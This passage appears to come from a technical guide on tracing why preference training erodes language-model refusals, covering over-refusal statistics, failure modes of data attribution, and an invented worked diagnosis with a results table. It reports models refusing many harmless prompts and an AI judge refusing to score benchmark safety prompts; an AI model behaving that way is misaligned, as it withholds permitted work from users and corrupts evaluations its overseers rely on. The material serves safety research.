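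The side effects varied as much. Over-refusal on OR-Bench stayed fairly stable in three models, but Llama 70B refused more than 20% of harmless prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. Its score on open-ended answers also dropped sharply, though its accuracy on multiple-choice tests held up. In larger runs with data from other sources, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's main set and 70% of its hard set after 50,000 pairs, while Qwen 72B's refusals stayed stable even at 100,000. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords, so these rates are rough.

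They also found that mixing in general preference data made models less safe, and they advise against it. They measured only attack success in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would have limited the over-refusal.

The study shows that a few thousand pairs can be enough to make a model refuse more, but not that a lack of such pairs caused an earlier loss of refusals, since adding them could increase refusals even if the loss had another cause.

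### How an explanation can fail

The easiest failure to overlook is redundancy, where removing one group of pairs changes little because another group has the same effect. Suppose the SFT checkpoint's log odds of refusing a prompt are 5, and two separate groups of pairs each lower them by 10, so that they are −15 after training. Removing only one group raises them to −5, which is still a refusal rate below 1%, so each group looks irrelevant. Removing both restores a rate above 99%. Measuring the log odds as well as the refusal rate would show each group's effect, and so would adding one group back to data that contain neither.

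In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, with responses from a stronger Gemini model. Gemini 3 Flash learned to express doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing their responses with OLMo's originals stopped the behaviour. The researchers think related behaviour in the rest of the data teaches the same doubt when the obvious examples are removed.

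The behaviour may also predate preference training. Removing preference pairs can't undo what the model learned in SFT, which probably explains why Bhalla and colleagues' fan-fiction filter failed. Testing the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts is a good first check because it takes little compute, though a weak tendency may show up only in the checkpoint's log odds.

The effect of removing one pair also depends on which others are removed. In the earlier example with 100 labels, each removal made the remaining labels easier to outweigh. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that standard influence functions can't capture such interactions. The developer therefore has to test removing the whole group, because removing a tenth of it may not produce a tenth of the effect.

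A faulty judge can create an effect or hide one. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, a check validated by human annotators found that 36.5% of 218,901 supposed refusals were probably not refusals. The main finding held after the correction, but an edit to the training data that changes how much a model hedges could also change the number of such errors. A judge can also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude would not score two of a benchmark's six safety prompts, whatever the model had answered, so the average covered only four, with no sign that two were missing. Counting the judge's own refusals would expose the problem.

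The last failure comes from testing on the prompts that defined the behaviour. Suppose the checkpoints before and after DPO both refuse each of 1,000 borderline prompts half the time. In one sample from each, about 250 prompts will be refused before DPO and answered after it, purely by chance. A model retrained on edited data that still refuses half the time will answer only about half of those 250, so the edit will appear to have halved the problem when it had no effect. Goodfire avoided this by building its probe from generated prompts and testing on real ones. However, both sets had the same format, and its check with more varied formatting instructions used only 10 prompts. Egida's split by topic and jailbreak style is stricter.

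### A worked diagnosis

In this invented case, a model refuses 88% of 500 held-out harmful prompts after SFT and 64% after DPO. Its refusal rate on 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones falls from 24% to 9%.

The developer first checks the judge by reading all 60 non-refusals of harmful prompts from the SFT checkpoint and all 180 from the DPO model. In each set, one in six is a safe partial answer, so harmful compliance rose from 10% before DPO to 30% after it. Next, the developer repeats DPO on the unedited data with five seeds. Harmful compliance is between 28% and 32% each time, so the rise isn't specific to one run.

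Using a separate set of prompts, the developer then ranks the 200,000 preference pairs and reads the top 5,000. In 2,000 of them, an answer to a harmful prompt beat a warranted refusal. Most of the other 3,000 correct over-refusals. The developer retrains on several versions of the data, again with five seeds each:

| Training data | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% | 9% |
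| 5,000 random pairs removed | 30% | 9% |
| Top 5,000 removed | 21% | 15% |
| Only the 2,000 bad pairs removed | 23% | 10% |
| The 2,000 relabelled | 15% | 14% |
| All 8,000 refusal-compliance pairs removed | 19% | 17% |
| Same, with the 2,000 added back | 27% | 16% |

Maths accuracy stays within a point throughout. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points for harmful compliance and 2.5 for over-refusal, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1 point for harmful compliance and 1.6 for over-refusal.

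Removing the 2,000 bad pairs lowers harmful compliance by 7 points, compared with 9 points for removing all 5,000, and the one-point rise in over-refusal is within the noise. The other 3,000 pairs should stay. Relabelling lowers harmful compliance further but raises over-refusal by 5 points, so the developer chooses removal. Adding the 2,000 pairs back to the stripped dataset raises harmful compliance by 8 points, which confirms that they can cause the behaviour without other refusal-compliance pairs.

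After retraining without the refusal-compliance pairs, harmful compliance is still 9 points above its level at the SFT checkpoint. Removing 8,000 random pairs instead leaves harmful compliance unchanged, so the labels on refusals explain about 11 of the 20 points that preference training added. The rest could come from likelihood displacement, a preference for formatting, or further training of any kind. To test for likelihood displacement, the developer keeps the dataset without the refusal-compliance pairs and adds a supervised term to the loss.
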